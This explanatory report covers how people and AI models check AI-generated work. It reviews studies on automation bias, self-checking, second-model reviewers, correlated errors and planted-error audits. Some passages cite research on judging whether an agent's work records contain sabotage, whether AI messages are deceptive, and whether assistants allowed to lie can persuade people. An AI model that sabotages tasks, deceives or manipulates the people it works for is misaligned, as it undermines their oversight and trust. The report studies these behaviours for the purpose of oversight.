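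The remaining error was larger than the effect of the label. Whichever label they saw, teachers were on average between 1.4 and 1.9 points from the fair grade. A teacher who accepted the proposed 5 would have been 3 points away, and one who counted the correct answers on the list would have reached the fair grade. Goulas and colleagues had no group that graded without a proposed grade, so the experiment can't show how much of the error came from seeing the 5. But hiding the label would have reduced the error by at most 0.3 points.

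The teachers who rated the supposed grader as more able tended to leave the harsh grade closer to 5. In the researchers' analysis, these ratings account for about 73% of the label's effect. But the teachers gave the ratings after grading, so some may have rated the grader highly to justify a choice they had already made.

The effect of the AI label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but they give no reason to assume that the colleague who is most enthusiastic about using AI will be the best at checking its work.

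Concealing the AI's role would also have a drawback for the analyst with a brief, because a colleague who doesn't know that a model wrote the draft might not know to look for invented quotations and figures from the wrong column. The colleague can form an answer first and learn afterwards where the draft came from, which avoids most of the conflict between concealing the AI's role and disclosing it.

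### Where EU law requires two people

The EU's AI Act requires a second check for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing their faces with a database. Under Article 14(5), an organisation may not act on a match until at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. They must have the necessary competence, training and authority, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. The requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

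The rule is not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, after delays in preparing the technical standards companies need to comply. The requirements for this category of high-risk system will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

How much protection the second person gives depends on how separately the two people work in practice. If each person wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly confirm 1% of them. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, that figure rises to 5.5%. Two people could easily make correlated mistakes when they look at the same pair of similar faces on a screen where the pair is labeled a match.

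*Recital 73*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, allows one of the two to be the person operating the system. It also says that automatic log entries can be enough to record the two checks. A log can prove that two people pressed "confirm", but not that either of them examined the faces. It also does not show whether the second person knew the first one's answer. An organisation that wants two real checks would have to design the system to hide that answer, and could include known false matches to see whether people reject them.

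### How to put the question

The analyst should ask a question the colleague can answer without seeing the AI's draft. For the nine-figure brief, the analyst could send the filing, ask "What was this company's operating margin in the second quarter?", and then compare the colleague's answer with the AI's. Asking "Does this look right?" about the draft works poorly because it shows the colleague the AI's answer and suggests that the analyst has already accepted it.

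The colleague needs the original request, the source and any definitions that affect the answer. For instance, if the client excludes one-off costs from operating income, a colleague who doesn't know this will flag a correct figure as wrong. The analyst can also check their own understanding of the request by forwarding the client's message and asking the colleague what the brief should cover, which takes about a minute.

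It is best to hold back the AI's answer, its stated confidence and the analyst's own opinion until the colleague has answered. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. They also found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, partly because they were overconfident in their own information. So the colleague should see the AI's answer after giving their own, and the analyst and colleague should then look at the evidence wherever the two answers differ.

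Answering from scratch takes longer than glancing at a draft. If looking up all nine figures would take the colleague 18 minutes, the analyst can ask for only the one or two that would do the most harm if wrong. For work too long to redo, such as a forty-page memo, the analyst can ask the colleague to answer the memo's central question from the main documents before reading its conclusion, or to check one risky claim against its source. Even if the colleague finds no problem, the rest of the memo is still unchecked.

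People often decide to check an AI's work because it has been unreliable before. In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. Of those who had trouble with unreliable outputs, 91.5% said they verified what the AI told them, compared with 80.8% of the others. Verification can mean consulting a website or another model as well as a person, so these figures are an upper limit on how many people ask someone else. The survey also can't show whether unreliable outputs led people to verify more, since people who verify more will discover more unreliable outputs.

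Doubt is a sensible reason to ask, but it shouldn't be the only one. The film-review participants asked for help almost as often when the AI was right as when it was wrong, and an analyst who has misread a request feels no doubt. An office can therefore decide in advance which outputs always need a second person, such as a brief for a new client or a recommendation that is hard to reverse. For routine briefs, the three-minute saving calculated earlier is a useful limit on the time spent getting a second opinion, so a two-minute question to someone who knows the company can be worthwhile, but a full review usually isn't.

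An analyst should check a draft before asking a colleague to review it, because a colleague who receives many unchecked drafts may start approving them without looking. It helps to tell the colleague exactly what has and hasn't been checked: "I've compared the revenue figures with the filings, but I'm not sure which costs belong in the margin."

If the two answers differ, the analyst and the colleague should check the filing together to find out why, instead of deferring to whoever is more senior or more certain. The colleague may have used a different definition, or the AI may have used the wrong column. If the filing doesn't settle the question, a third person can decide, as an arbitrator does in breast screening. If the answers agree, the analyst can be more confident, but only to the extent that the colleague reached the answer independently.

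## Using another AI model as the checker

In the last section's example, a colleague's full review of a routine brief wasn't worth the interruption. A review by an AI model takes almost no human time. Lijo ran 540 sessions in which models drafted and reviewed briefs, which would have cost $9.27 in total at list prices, or less than two cents each. At that price, an analyst could run a review on every brief. The benefit depends on how many errors the review catches that the analyst would miss, and on whether the analyst checks less carefully because of it.

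A model can recheck its own output, check another model's output, or help a person to check.

### A model that rechecks its own work

In one setup Ahuja tested on financial documents, each model checked its answers against the source and corrected them. A run took 22 seconds, 2.3 times as long as the plain setup and nearly twice as long as the setup that only added citations and confidence scores.

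Ahuja found no gain in accuracy from self-checking. The self-checking setup was more accurate than the plain setup for 4 combinations of task and model and less accurate for 11. Coin flips would split at least that unevenly about 12% of the time, so this isn't good evidence of harm either. It's also unclear whether the rereading lowered the scores, because average accuracy was 94.8% both with the self-check and with citations and confidence scores alone, compared with 96.2% for the plain setup.

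The self-check raised the share of cited passages that occur in the source from 93.3% to 95.2%, though a simple text search can find invented quotations with less effort. It also reduced the share of answers needing human review from 49% to 44%. But after that review, more than 1% of answers were still wrong in 4 of 20 configurations, compared with 3 of 20 without the self-check.

Another kind of self-check is to ask the model the same question several times and treat agreement as a sign that the answer is right. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on records of an AI agent's work that might contain sabotage. The model gave the same answer all five times for 62% of the records, and agreement separated its right answers from its wrong ones barely better than chance (an AUC of 0.56). Repeating the question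 can expose only mistakes that vary between attempts, not those the model makes every time.

Model checks do help on some tasks. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared five kinds, including self-correction, repeated sampling and a debate between models. None was best in every case. Expensive checks sometimes did worse than cheap ones, and some lowered accuracy because the extra passes produced conflicting judgements. A single check could multiply the running time by up to 29 and the cost by up to 53.

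Ro and colleagues also planted faults in different steps of long jobs. Faults in the last step did the most damage, followed by faults in the first, where a misread instruction affects everything after it. Later steps often repaired faults in the middle steps. A system that used such findings to decide which steps to check, and how, was 18.3% more accurate on average than one without checks. When an agent's job is too long to check in full, the analyst can therefore start with how the agent understood the request and with the finished output.

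### A second model that checks the first

Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review briefs that each gave nine figures from company filings. Some briefs contained one planted error. The filings came out after the model's training data were collected, so it couldn't know the figures from memory. It could look up one line of one company's filing at a time, so checking all nine figures took nine look-ups. Lijo first fixed the number of look-ups and gave the model 25 flawed briefs for each number.

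| Look-ups | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

The zero in the first row is partly due to the scoring, which counted an error as caught only if the reviewer replaced it with the true figure. That is nearly impossible without opening the filing. With a single look-up, the reviewer found the error more often than the 15% expected from a random look-up, so it was evidently able to pick out suspicious figures. The perfect score in the last row comes from 25 briefs, so a full check could still plausibly miss up to 11% of errors of this kind.

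In the next test, the reviewer chose how much to check. It was told the true error rate, that each look-up took 3 minutes, and that a missed error would waste ten hours. On those numbers, checking all nine figures was better than checking none if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. At 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in three quarters of the reviews. At 5%, it checked every figure in about half of them, and from 10% upwards it did so in all of them. It almost never checked only some of the figures, although a single look-up would have been the best choice at both 2% and 5%. At 5%, the expected total time spent on checking and lost to errors was about 23 minutes with one look-up, 27 with a full check and 30 with no check.

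Lijo then gave the reviewer a false error rate. Of the 40 drafts, 12 (30%) contained an error. When the prompt gave the true rate, no wrong figure got through. When the prompt put the rate at 3%, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 9 of the 12 flawed drafts (22.5% of all briefs) went out with a wrong figure. Based on the times given in the prompt, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft and caused 135 minutes of later work.

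Warning the reviewer hardly helped. In another 40 reviews, the prompt gave the 3% figure but said to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of them, the reviewer called the figure unverified and then checked nothing. Across all 40 reviews, 17.5% of the briefs went out with an error. Lijo cites similar results from code review, where Alexopoulos and colleagues restored a model's ability to find flaws by removing misleading information from the prompt instead of warning the model about it.

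In these tests, the reviewer corrected every error except those where it never opened a line that would have exposed the mistake. When the prompt gave no error rate, it looked up every line in all 20 drafts. An analyst who uses a model as a reviewer should therefore require a look-up for every figure and leave out any praise of the drafter.

Those 20 drafts contained no errors, so the review corrected nothing. Drafting with the small model and reviewing with Sonnet cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the brief alone. When a stronger model is available to review, it may be simpler to let it do the task.

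Lijo tested one reviewer model on errors that can be checked against a filing, so the experiment can't show whether the same model would notice a misleading sentence or a missing fact. VG's second model has to make that kind of judgement when it filters suggested headlines and search terms.

### When two models make the same mistake

Shi and colleagues measured how much the mistakes of models and people overlap, using 3,957 questions with known answers from eight datasets. Some questions asked whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, and others tested factual knowledge or reasoning. The study collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. Three people answered each question without help, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

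The two main AI models in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, come from different companies, but their mistakes had a correlation of 0.60. The correlation between a model's mistakes and those of the group of three people was 0.41. Sonnet was wrong on 33% of the questions that Shi and colleagues kept for testing. Of the questions Sonnet got wrong, Gemini answered about 24% correctly and the people about 37%, even though the people were slightly less accurate than Gemini overall.

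Suppose each checker misses 40% of flawed outputs. Under the formula for two checkers from the previous section, a correlation of 0.41 means that 26% of flawed outputs get past both checkers, and the second catches about 35% of the errors that the first missed. With a correlation of 0.60, 30% get past both, and the second checker catches only 24% of the errors that the first missed. If the misses were independent, it would catch 60%.

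This is only an illustration, because the correlations come from people and models answering questions, and nobody has shown that they are the same for checking drafts. One colleague's mistakes may also overlap with a model's more or less than those of three people voting. But these figures are no reason to think that another company's model would make mistakes independent of the first model's.

### A model that helps a person check

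Shi and colleagues also tested two ways of helping people answer the same questions. In one, Sonnet offered up to three answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The table compares people's accuracy with and without help. The figures for questions the AI got right are derived from the other published results.

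| Help | AI was right | AI was wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers (Sonnet) | 76% → 84% | 36.7% → 20.6% | 62.5% → 61.7% |
| Smaller questions (Gemini) | 78% → 89% | 36.2% → 21.8% | 62.5% → 64.5% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, because people did better on questions the AI got right and worse on questions it got wrong. That second effect matters more for someone whose job is to catch the AI's errors. Of the questions Sonnet got wrong, people answered more than a third correctly without help, but only about a fifth when they saw its suggestions.

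Offering alternatives didn't prevent this. On questions about deception, when Sonnet favoured a wrong answer but the list also included the right one, people picking from the list chose correctly only 11% of the time. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet favoured, so its reasons alone must have swayed them. The smaller questions often left people little to do. For one set of questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the smaller questions.

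In one case, a trading agent bought shares after getting insider tips and told its manager about the tips. The report wasn't deceptive according to the answer key, and all three unaided people agreed. All three people who saw Sonnet's suggestions called it deceptive, but they were less confident on average than the unaided group. They seem to have doubted the suggestion but followed it.

Some of the difference between the kinds of help may come from who received each one, because Shi and colleagues can't show that they assigned people at random. Accuracy on factual questions fell 26 points when people saw Sonnet's suggestions, probably in part because the helpers worked without web search.

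In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people and found that even long checks could fail. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions each about surgery, law and Lojban (an invented language). For each question, the freelancers saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4.

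People with the list got 73% right and those without it got 74%. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so accepting all of them would have done as well as 20 minutes of research per question. A separate group of ten people who saw no AI answer also got 73%. After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suspect that finding support for any one of the model's claims made people trust its conclusion. Experts thought only about 40% of the points suggested in the lists would help a non-expert.

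In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people discussed similar questions with GPT-3.5, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading the arguments made no significant difference overall, but those people did better on the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong. That result is encouraging, but Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned the comparison, and it is hard to reconcile with the results for Sonnet's lists of possible answers, so it needs repeating. Both experiments used models from 2023 and topics that most participants knew little about.

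### When help made people faster and more accurate

The best evidence for giving people AI help comes from *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant doesn't respond. In Los Angeles, court attorneys have about four minutes to check each debt case against more than a dozen legal requirements, and a case file averages 55 pages.

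Worledge and colleagues built an assistant on GPT-4.1 that recommends whether a case meets each requirement. The model first picks out relevant quotations and tables, and software confirms that they are in the file. The model then writes its recommendation from the confirmed passages, and the reviewer can open the page where each one appears. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly gave half of them access to the assistant.

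Students with the assistant judged about 94% of the requirements correctly, compared with 88% for those without it, and took 25.9% less time. They accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes and gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its wrong advice.

The quotations probably help explain why this worked when other kinds of help failed. Most of the requirements where students saved the most time involved searching several pages for one fact, such as the date of the last payment. Finding that date takes a while, but a student can confirm it on a highlighted page in seconds. None of the help that Shi and colleagues or Recchia and colleagues tested led people so directly to the evidence.

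The assistant was also right more often, about 93% of the time compared with 65% for Sonnet in the study by Shi and colleagues. In that study, people who saw possible answers gained 7.3 percentage points in accuracy where Sonnet was right and lost 16.1 where it was wrong. If those shifts stayed the same, showing people possible answers would raise overall accuracy whenever the AI was wrong on less than about 31% of questions, though people would still catch fewer of the AI's errors.

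That difference affects whether the court's results apply to a brief. The students were checking documents that lawyers had filed, so the assistant's mistakes were separate from any defects in the case. When an AI wrote the brief, the assistant may make the same error that the analyst is looking for.

The study is also weak evidence about rare, serious errors. Only 11 of the 204 case reviews in each group involved a defect that should have blocked the judgment. Students without the assistant rejected 8 of the 11, and students with it rejected 9. Much of the overall gain came from fewer false alarms. Students with the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but the difference wasn't significant, so the study can't show how much the human review added.

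### Choosing between a person's answer and a model's

Collecting the two answers separately keeps the model from influencing the person. Someone then has to decide which answer to use when they differ. For a rule that chooses between them,

gain over the AI alone = AI errors it replaces with right answers − right AI answers it replaces with errors,

with both counted as shares of all questions.

In the study by Shi and colleagues, unaided people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of questions, while Sonnet was right and the people were wrong on 15.5%. A rule that always picked the correct answer when only one of them was right would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%, whereas always taking the human answer would have lowered it to 62.5%.

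Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing of people with models. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the people or the model alone, whichever was more accurate. Some rules helped a little. Across all the test questions, the best rule for choosing between Sonnet and unaided people reached 68.0%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone and 79.1% for always choosing correctly between the two.

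The rules mostly failed because they relied on confidence. Sonnet's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones only moderately well, with an AUC of 0.73, and agreement among the three people did worse, at 0.64. Confidence is least useful when the model is sure but wrong, which is when a person is most needed. On unsafe instructions for household robots, one rule discarded 39 correct human answers because Sonnet had given the same wrong answer five times.

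Choosing the human answer more often didn't solve the problem. Another rule chose it on 83 more questions, which corrected 17 of Sonnet's errors but introduced 16 new ones. With Gemini, the same kind of rule always chose the model's answer, so it missed all 418 corrections that people could have made.

An analyst who has the filing can respond to a disagreement by checking it, rather than by choosing the more confident answer. When exactly one of Sonnet and the people was right, Sonnet was wrong 45% of the time, so there was little reason to favor either side.

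### First checker, only checker or neither

A model makes a good first checker when a source can settle each point and the instructions require it to open that source every time. For the brief with nine figures, the analyst can ask a second model to look up each figure and return its value, page, row label and column heading. A program can then compare those values with the draft. The second model can do this without seeing the draft, so the draft's figures don't influence what it reports.

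The analyst should look at the evidence before the model's conclusion. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results but not its verdict. For a client brief, the analyst can check the riskiest figures before opening the second model's results. Shi and colleagues suggest this order but haven't tested it.

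Whether a person should still check everything depends on how many errors get past the model. Suppose 10% of briefs contain an error, an error that is missed takes up 590 more minutes than one caught in time, and a person needs 9 minutes to check all the figures. If the model catches 80% of the errors, 2% of briefs still contain one, and a person who found them all would save an average of about 12 minutes per brief, which is more than the check takes. If the model catches 90%, the saving falls to about 6 minutes, which is less than the check takes. The real saving is probably smaller in both cases, because people may also miss the errors that got past the model.

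A model can be the only checker once audits of the briefs it has passed show a low enough error rate. With these costs, the limit is about 1.5%, and it takes roughly 200 audits with no errors found to show that the rate is below it. Low-stakes work needs less evidence. Suppose a wrong figure in an internal note would waste half an hour. By the earlier calculation, the note could go out unread at a 10% error rate, and a two-cent review should improve on that as long as it raises few false alarms.

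Catching some errors takes a person who knows the job. If the client's message is ambiguous, a second model may misread it the same way the first did and confirm nine figures for the wrong quarter. In that case, a one-minute question to someone who knows the client is a better check than any number of look-ups.

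## Finding out whether the checking still catches errors

An analyst who catches 80% of flawed briefs in January may catch far fewer by June while still approving briefs at the same pace. People who study automation give four main explanations for such a decline. Errors may become so rare that the reviewer stops expecting them. The reviewer may come to trust the AI. The number of drafts may grow while the hours for reviewing them don't. A reviewer who no longer does the task by hand may also get worse at spotting mistakes in it.

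Psychologists have measured the effect of rarity many times, though mostly with images rather than documents. Experiments show that people follow wrong AI advice, but it's less clear that trust has to build up first. The effect of volume can mostly be worked out with arithmetic, and there is little evidence on lost skill.

### When errors become rare

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the first experiments on it, by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

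A reviewer's miss rate can rise because they have become worse at telling flawed drafts from clean ones (lower sensitivity) or because they want more evidence before calling a draft flawed (a stricter criterion). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion became much stricter, but their sensitivity didn't reliably change.

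A higher threshold for objecting can even make a reviewer right more often. Suppose a reviewer's suspicion averages 0 for clean drafts and 2.5 for flawed ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. A reviewer who objects whenever suspicion exceeds 1.22 misses 10% of flawed drafts and wrongly objects to 11% of clean ones. With a threshold of 1.98, the reviewer misses 30% of flawed drafts but wrongly objects to only 2.4% of clean ones. If 1% of drafts are flawed, the higher threshold cuts wrong verdicts from 11% of all drafts to 2.7%. But it also triples the number of missed errors, which usually do far more harm than false alarms.

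Attention may also matter. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most of the missed rare targets to wandering thoughts.

The effect may be smaller in an office than in these experiments. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned the right answer after every image, probably because the feedback kept showing them that targets were rare. Few people who review AI work get such feedback. Smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts, which could mean that journals favoured striking results. In some classification tasks without feedback, people did the opposite and began counting milder cases as targets when real ones became rare. A reviewer might similarly start sending back good briefs over trivial wording.

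Even at full size, the effect doesn't cancel the benefit of a better AI. With Wolfe's miss rates, if the AI's error rate fell from 50% to 1%, the share of outputs with an undetected error would fall from 3.5% to 0.3%. But an office that assumed its reviewers still missed only 7% of errors would expect 0.07%, less than a quarter of the true figure.

### When nobody says that the AI was wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each person then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. On the first four, the assistant was always right for some people and always wrong for others. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the person's original answer. The table shows how often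 people then adopted the assistant's answer.

| Fifth question | Told the right answer after each discussion? | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person was unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Person was unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Person was confident and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Person was confident and right | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the AI's record made no significant difference, even when it had been wrong every time. In the experiment behind the last two rows, people without feedback could still partly tell true answers from false ones. When the AI argued against their view in the first four discussions, they accepted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones. But rejecting a false answer didn't make them warier on the fifth question. An analyst who rejects one wrong figure may likewise learn little about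 the AI unless someone confirms that the figure was wrong.

People relied heavily on the AI from the first discussion, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to distrust it until it proved itself. Reliance fell mainly when feedback exposed mistakes. Some evidence suggested that a good record raised reliance further, but the planned test of this found no significant increase. An analyst may therefore trust a new AI too much even without seeing a run of briefs without errors.

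These assistants were told to be as persuasive as possible and allowed to lie, so the percentages probably overstate how often an ordinary work assistant would persuade people. People adopted the AI's answer 17% of the time when it only stated the answer in one line, compared with 42% after a conversation.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they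 don't show how much the ten right suggestions at the start contributed to the drop.

### Physicians with a failing AI

A reviewer who has adjusted to a good AI may also fail to notice when it gets worse. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. They classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI, after reading that it had been 96% accurate in validation. The researchers had set the advice to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

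The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Since the AI was always wrong in the last block, the physicians must have ended up with its answer 42% of the time. Only 6 of the 48 mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed the decline.

Half the physicians had to classify each recording before they saw the advice, and could then revise their answer. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think a case through instead of just accepting an answer. It didn't help overall, and in the last block this group got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. The group's first answers stayed about as accurate throughout, so the recordings hadn't become harder. In the last block, anyone who switched to the AI's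 answer gave up a correct one.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians lost confidence in their own first answers sooner than they lost trust in the AI. Someone who keeps disagreeing with a system that is supposedly 96% accurate may blame themselves. A person who forms a view first can notice the disagreement but still not know who is right.

Earlier studies had better results. Schlicker and colleagues cite findings that cognitive forcing (Buçinca et al., 2021) and showing people only part of an explanation (de Jong et al., 2025) can each reduce overreliance. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before making their own judgement.

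The heart-sound trial is too small and unusual to overturn those findings. Each group had 24 people, and in the last block the sound and its on-screen picture came from different recordings, which may have confused them. The physicians also had no way to settle a disagreement, whereas an analyst can open the filing. So it still makes sense for the analyst to look up a figure before reading the draft, as long as they go back to the filing when the draft gives a different figure.

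The trial also shows why an organisation has to decide what it wants from a reviewer. Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or no worse than the person alone. In the first block, the physicians working with the AI did not beat the AI alone, which was right 90% of the time. In the later blocks they beat the AI but did worse than physicians working unaided.

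### Where programmers missed the defect

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded people's work closely enough to see at which step their checking failed. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had a defect that the automatic checks caught in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which the checks didn't catch. The participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions.

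The table follows the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results.

| What the participant did | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic checks | 65 | 92% |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 | 56% |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 49% |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 42% |
| Fixed it | 26 | 37% |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these steps, for a total of 28 (39%).

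Poor choices about what to check caused the most missed errors. In 23 tasks, people ran only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed this, because the balance should have been zero. Entering a cancelled charge was also a sensible test, but it couldn't reveal this defect. In five other tasks, people had evidence of the error in front of them but didn't see what it meant.

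Participants were usually confident even when they had missed or failed to fix the defect. This happened in 43 tasks, and in 34 of them they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes where they caught it, though they presumably spent some of the extra time fixing it. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no difference.

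A visible failure may make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task that had failed its checks, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is weak evidence.

Office reviewers could do better or worse than these participants. One participant admitted to trying less hard because the tasks felt low-stakes. But a third of the tasks contained a silent defect, and people would probably miss more if defects were rarer.

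### More drafts and less practice

None of these experiments increased the number of drafts that a reviewer had to check, but the likely effect follows from Lijo's detection curve, if the curve holds. Suppose an analyst has five hours a week for reviewing and takes five minutes on average to find an error. With 20 briefs a week, the analyst can spend 15 minutes on each and catch 95% of the errors. With 60 briefs, there are five minutes for each, and detection falls to 63%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the number missed rises 22-fold, from one every ten weeks to more than two a week, even if the analyst is as careful and skilled as before.

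In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more a system can do, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails. She called this an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same is happening with AI agents and that "oversight degrades the overseer". They base this on research into other kinds of automation and early studies of AI users, and haven't measured the effect in people who oversee agents.

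People often cite an MIT Media Lab study of false news as evidence of lost skill. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged whether four news items were real or fake, discussed the same items with an AI, and then judged new items alone. Their accuracy was about 21 percentage points higher with the AI's help. But in week 4 their accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower than in the first session, entirely because they missed more of the fake ones. About a quarter of them felt they were getting better at judging news, according to Conner-Simons in *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*.

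This is weak evidence of lasting skill loss. The 15.3-point fall was in judgements made just after people used the AI. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by 6.8 points, which could be due to chance. Rani and colleagues suggest that tiredness or a short-lived dependence on the AI may explain part of the larger fall. Their study had no comparison group that worked without AI. Participants also discussed only 12 items with the AI over the month, which seems too few to weaken a skill built up over years.

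Schlicker and colleagues also cite a 2025 observational study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues, which raised a similar concern about doctors who had been using AI. An office can test for skill loss by occasionally asking reviewers to do a task with no AI draft and comparing the results with their earlier work. A reviewer who always answers before seeing the AI's draft already produces this record of unaided work.

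### Why approval and override rates aren't enough

Many organisations track how often reviewers override the AI. If reviewers wrongly reject a share *f* of the correct drafts, then

override rate = *q* × *d* + (1 − *q*) × *f*.

Suppose an analyst rejected 8% of briefs in January and 2% in June, with no false alarms. The AI's error rate may have fallen from 10% to 2.5% while the analyst still caught 80% of errors, in which case the share of briefs with a missed error fell from 2% to 0.5%. Or the error rate may have stayed at 10% while the share of errors the analyst caught fell from 80% to 20%, in which case the share of briefs with a missed error rose from 2% to 8%. The approval rate rose from 92% to 98% in both cases.

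A steady override rate doesn't show that a reviewer is catching errors. A reviewer who rejects one draft in ten at random will have a steady rate but catch only about 10% of the errors.

### Planting errors to test the reviewer

Planting errors is the most direct way to measure the detection rate, and airports already do it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, mandatory in many countries, that inserts pictures of weapons and explosives into X-ray images of real bags. Screeners who spot one learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a standard must retrain.

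An office can run a simpler version:

1. Collect errors that the AI has actually made, including some that got past a reviewer, and sort them by kind.
2. Put each one into a draft that someone has already checked thoroughly, and adjust the surrounding sentences to fit.
3. Mix these drafts into the normal work. Tell reviewers that the office does this, but not which drafts contain planted errors.
4. Keep a list of the planted errors, and make sure that someone removes each one before the draft can go out.
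5. Count an error as found only if the reviewer points to it, since a reviewer may reject the draft for another reason.

If the reviewer finds *k* of *n* planted errors, the estimated detection rate is *p* = *k*/*n*. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit this result with 95% confidence:

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96.

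If checking finds 12 of 20 errors, the estimated detection rate is 60%, with a range of 39% to 78%. (The range of 36% to 81% given earlier comes from a more cautious method.) If 2% of drafts contain an error, a 60% detection rate lets errors through in 0.8% of briefs, while a 39% rate lets them through in 1.2%. If checking finds 60 of 100 errors, the range narrows to between 50% and 69%.

Showing that a reviewer has got worse takes even more planted errors. A fall from 16 out of 20 caught in January to 12 out of 20 in June could easily be chance. The office would need about 80 planted errors in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%. A small team can pool its reviewers' results to learn whether its checking still works, but it will rarely have enough data to judge one person.

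Planting many errors also changes what the office is trying to measure. If two of the office's 100 drafts a month contain real errors, adding ten drafts with planted errors raises the share of flawed drafts from 2% to 11%. Reviewers who get used to finding errors look for them more readily, so the test may overstate how well they do in a normal month.

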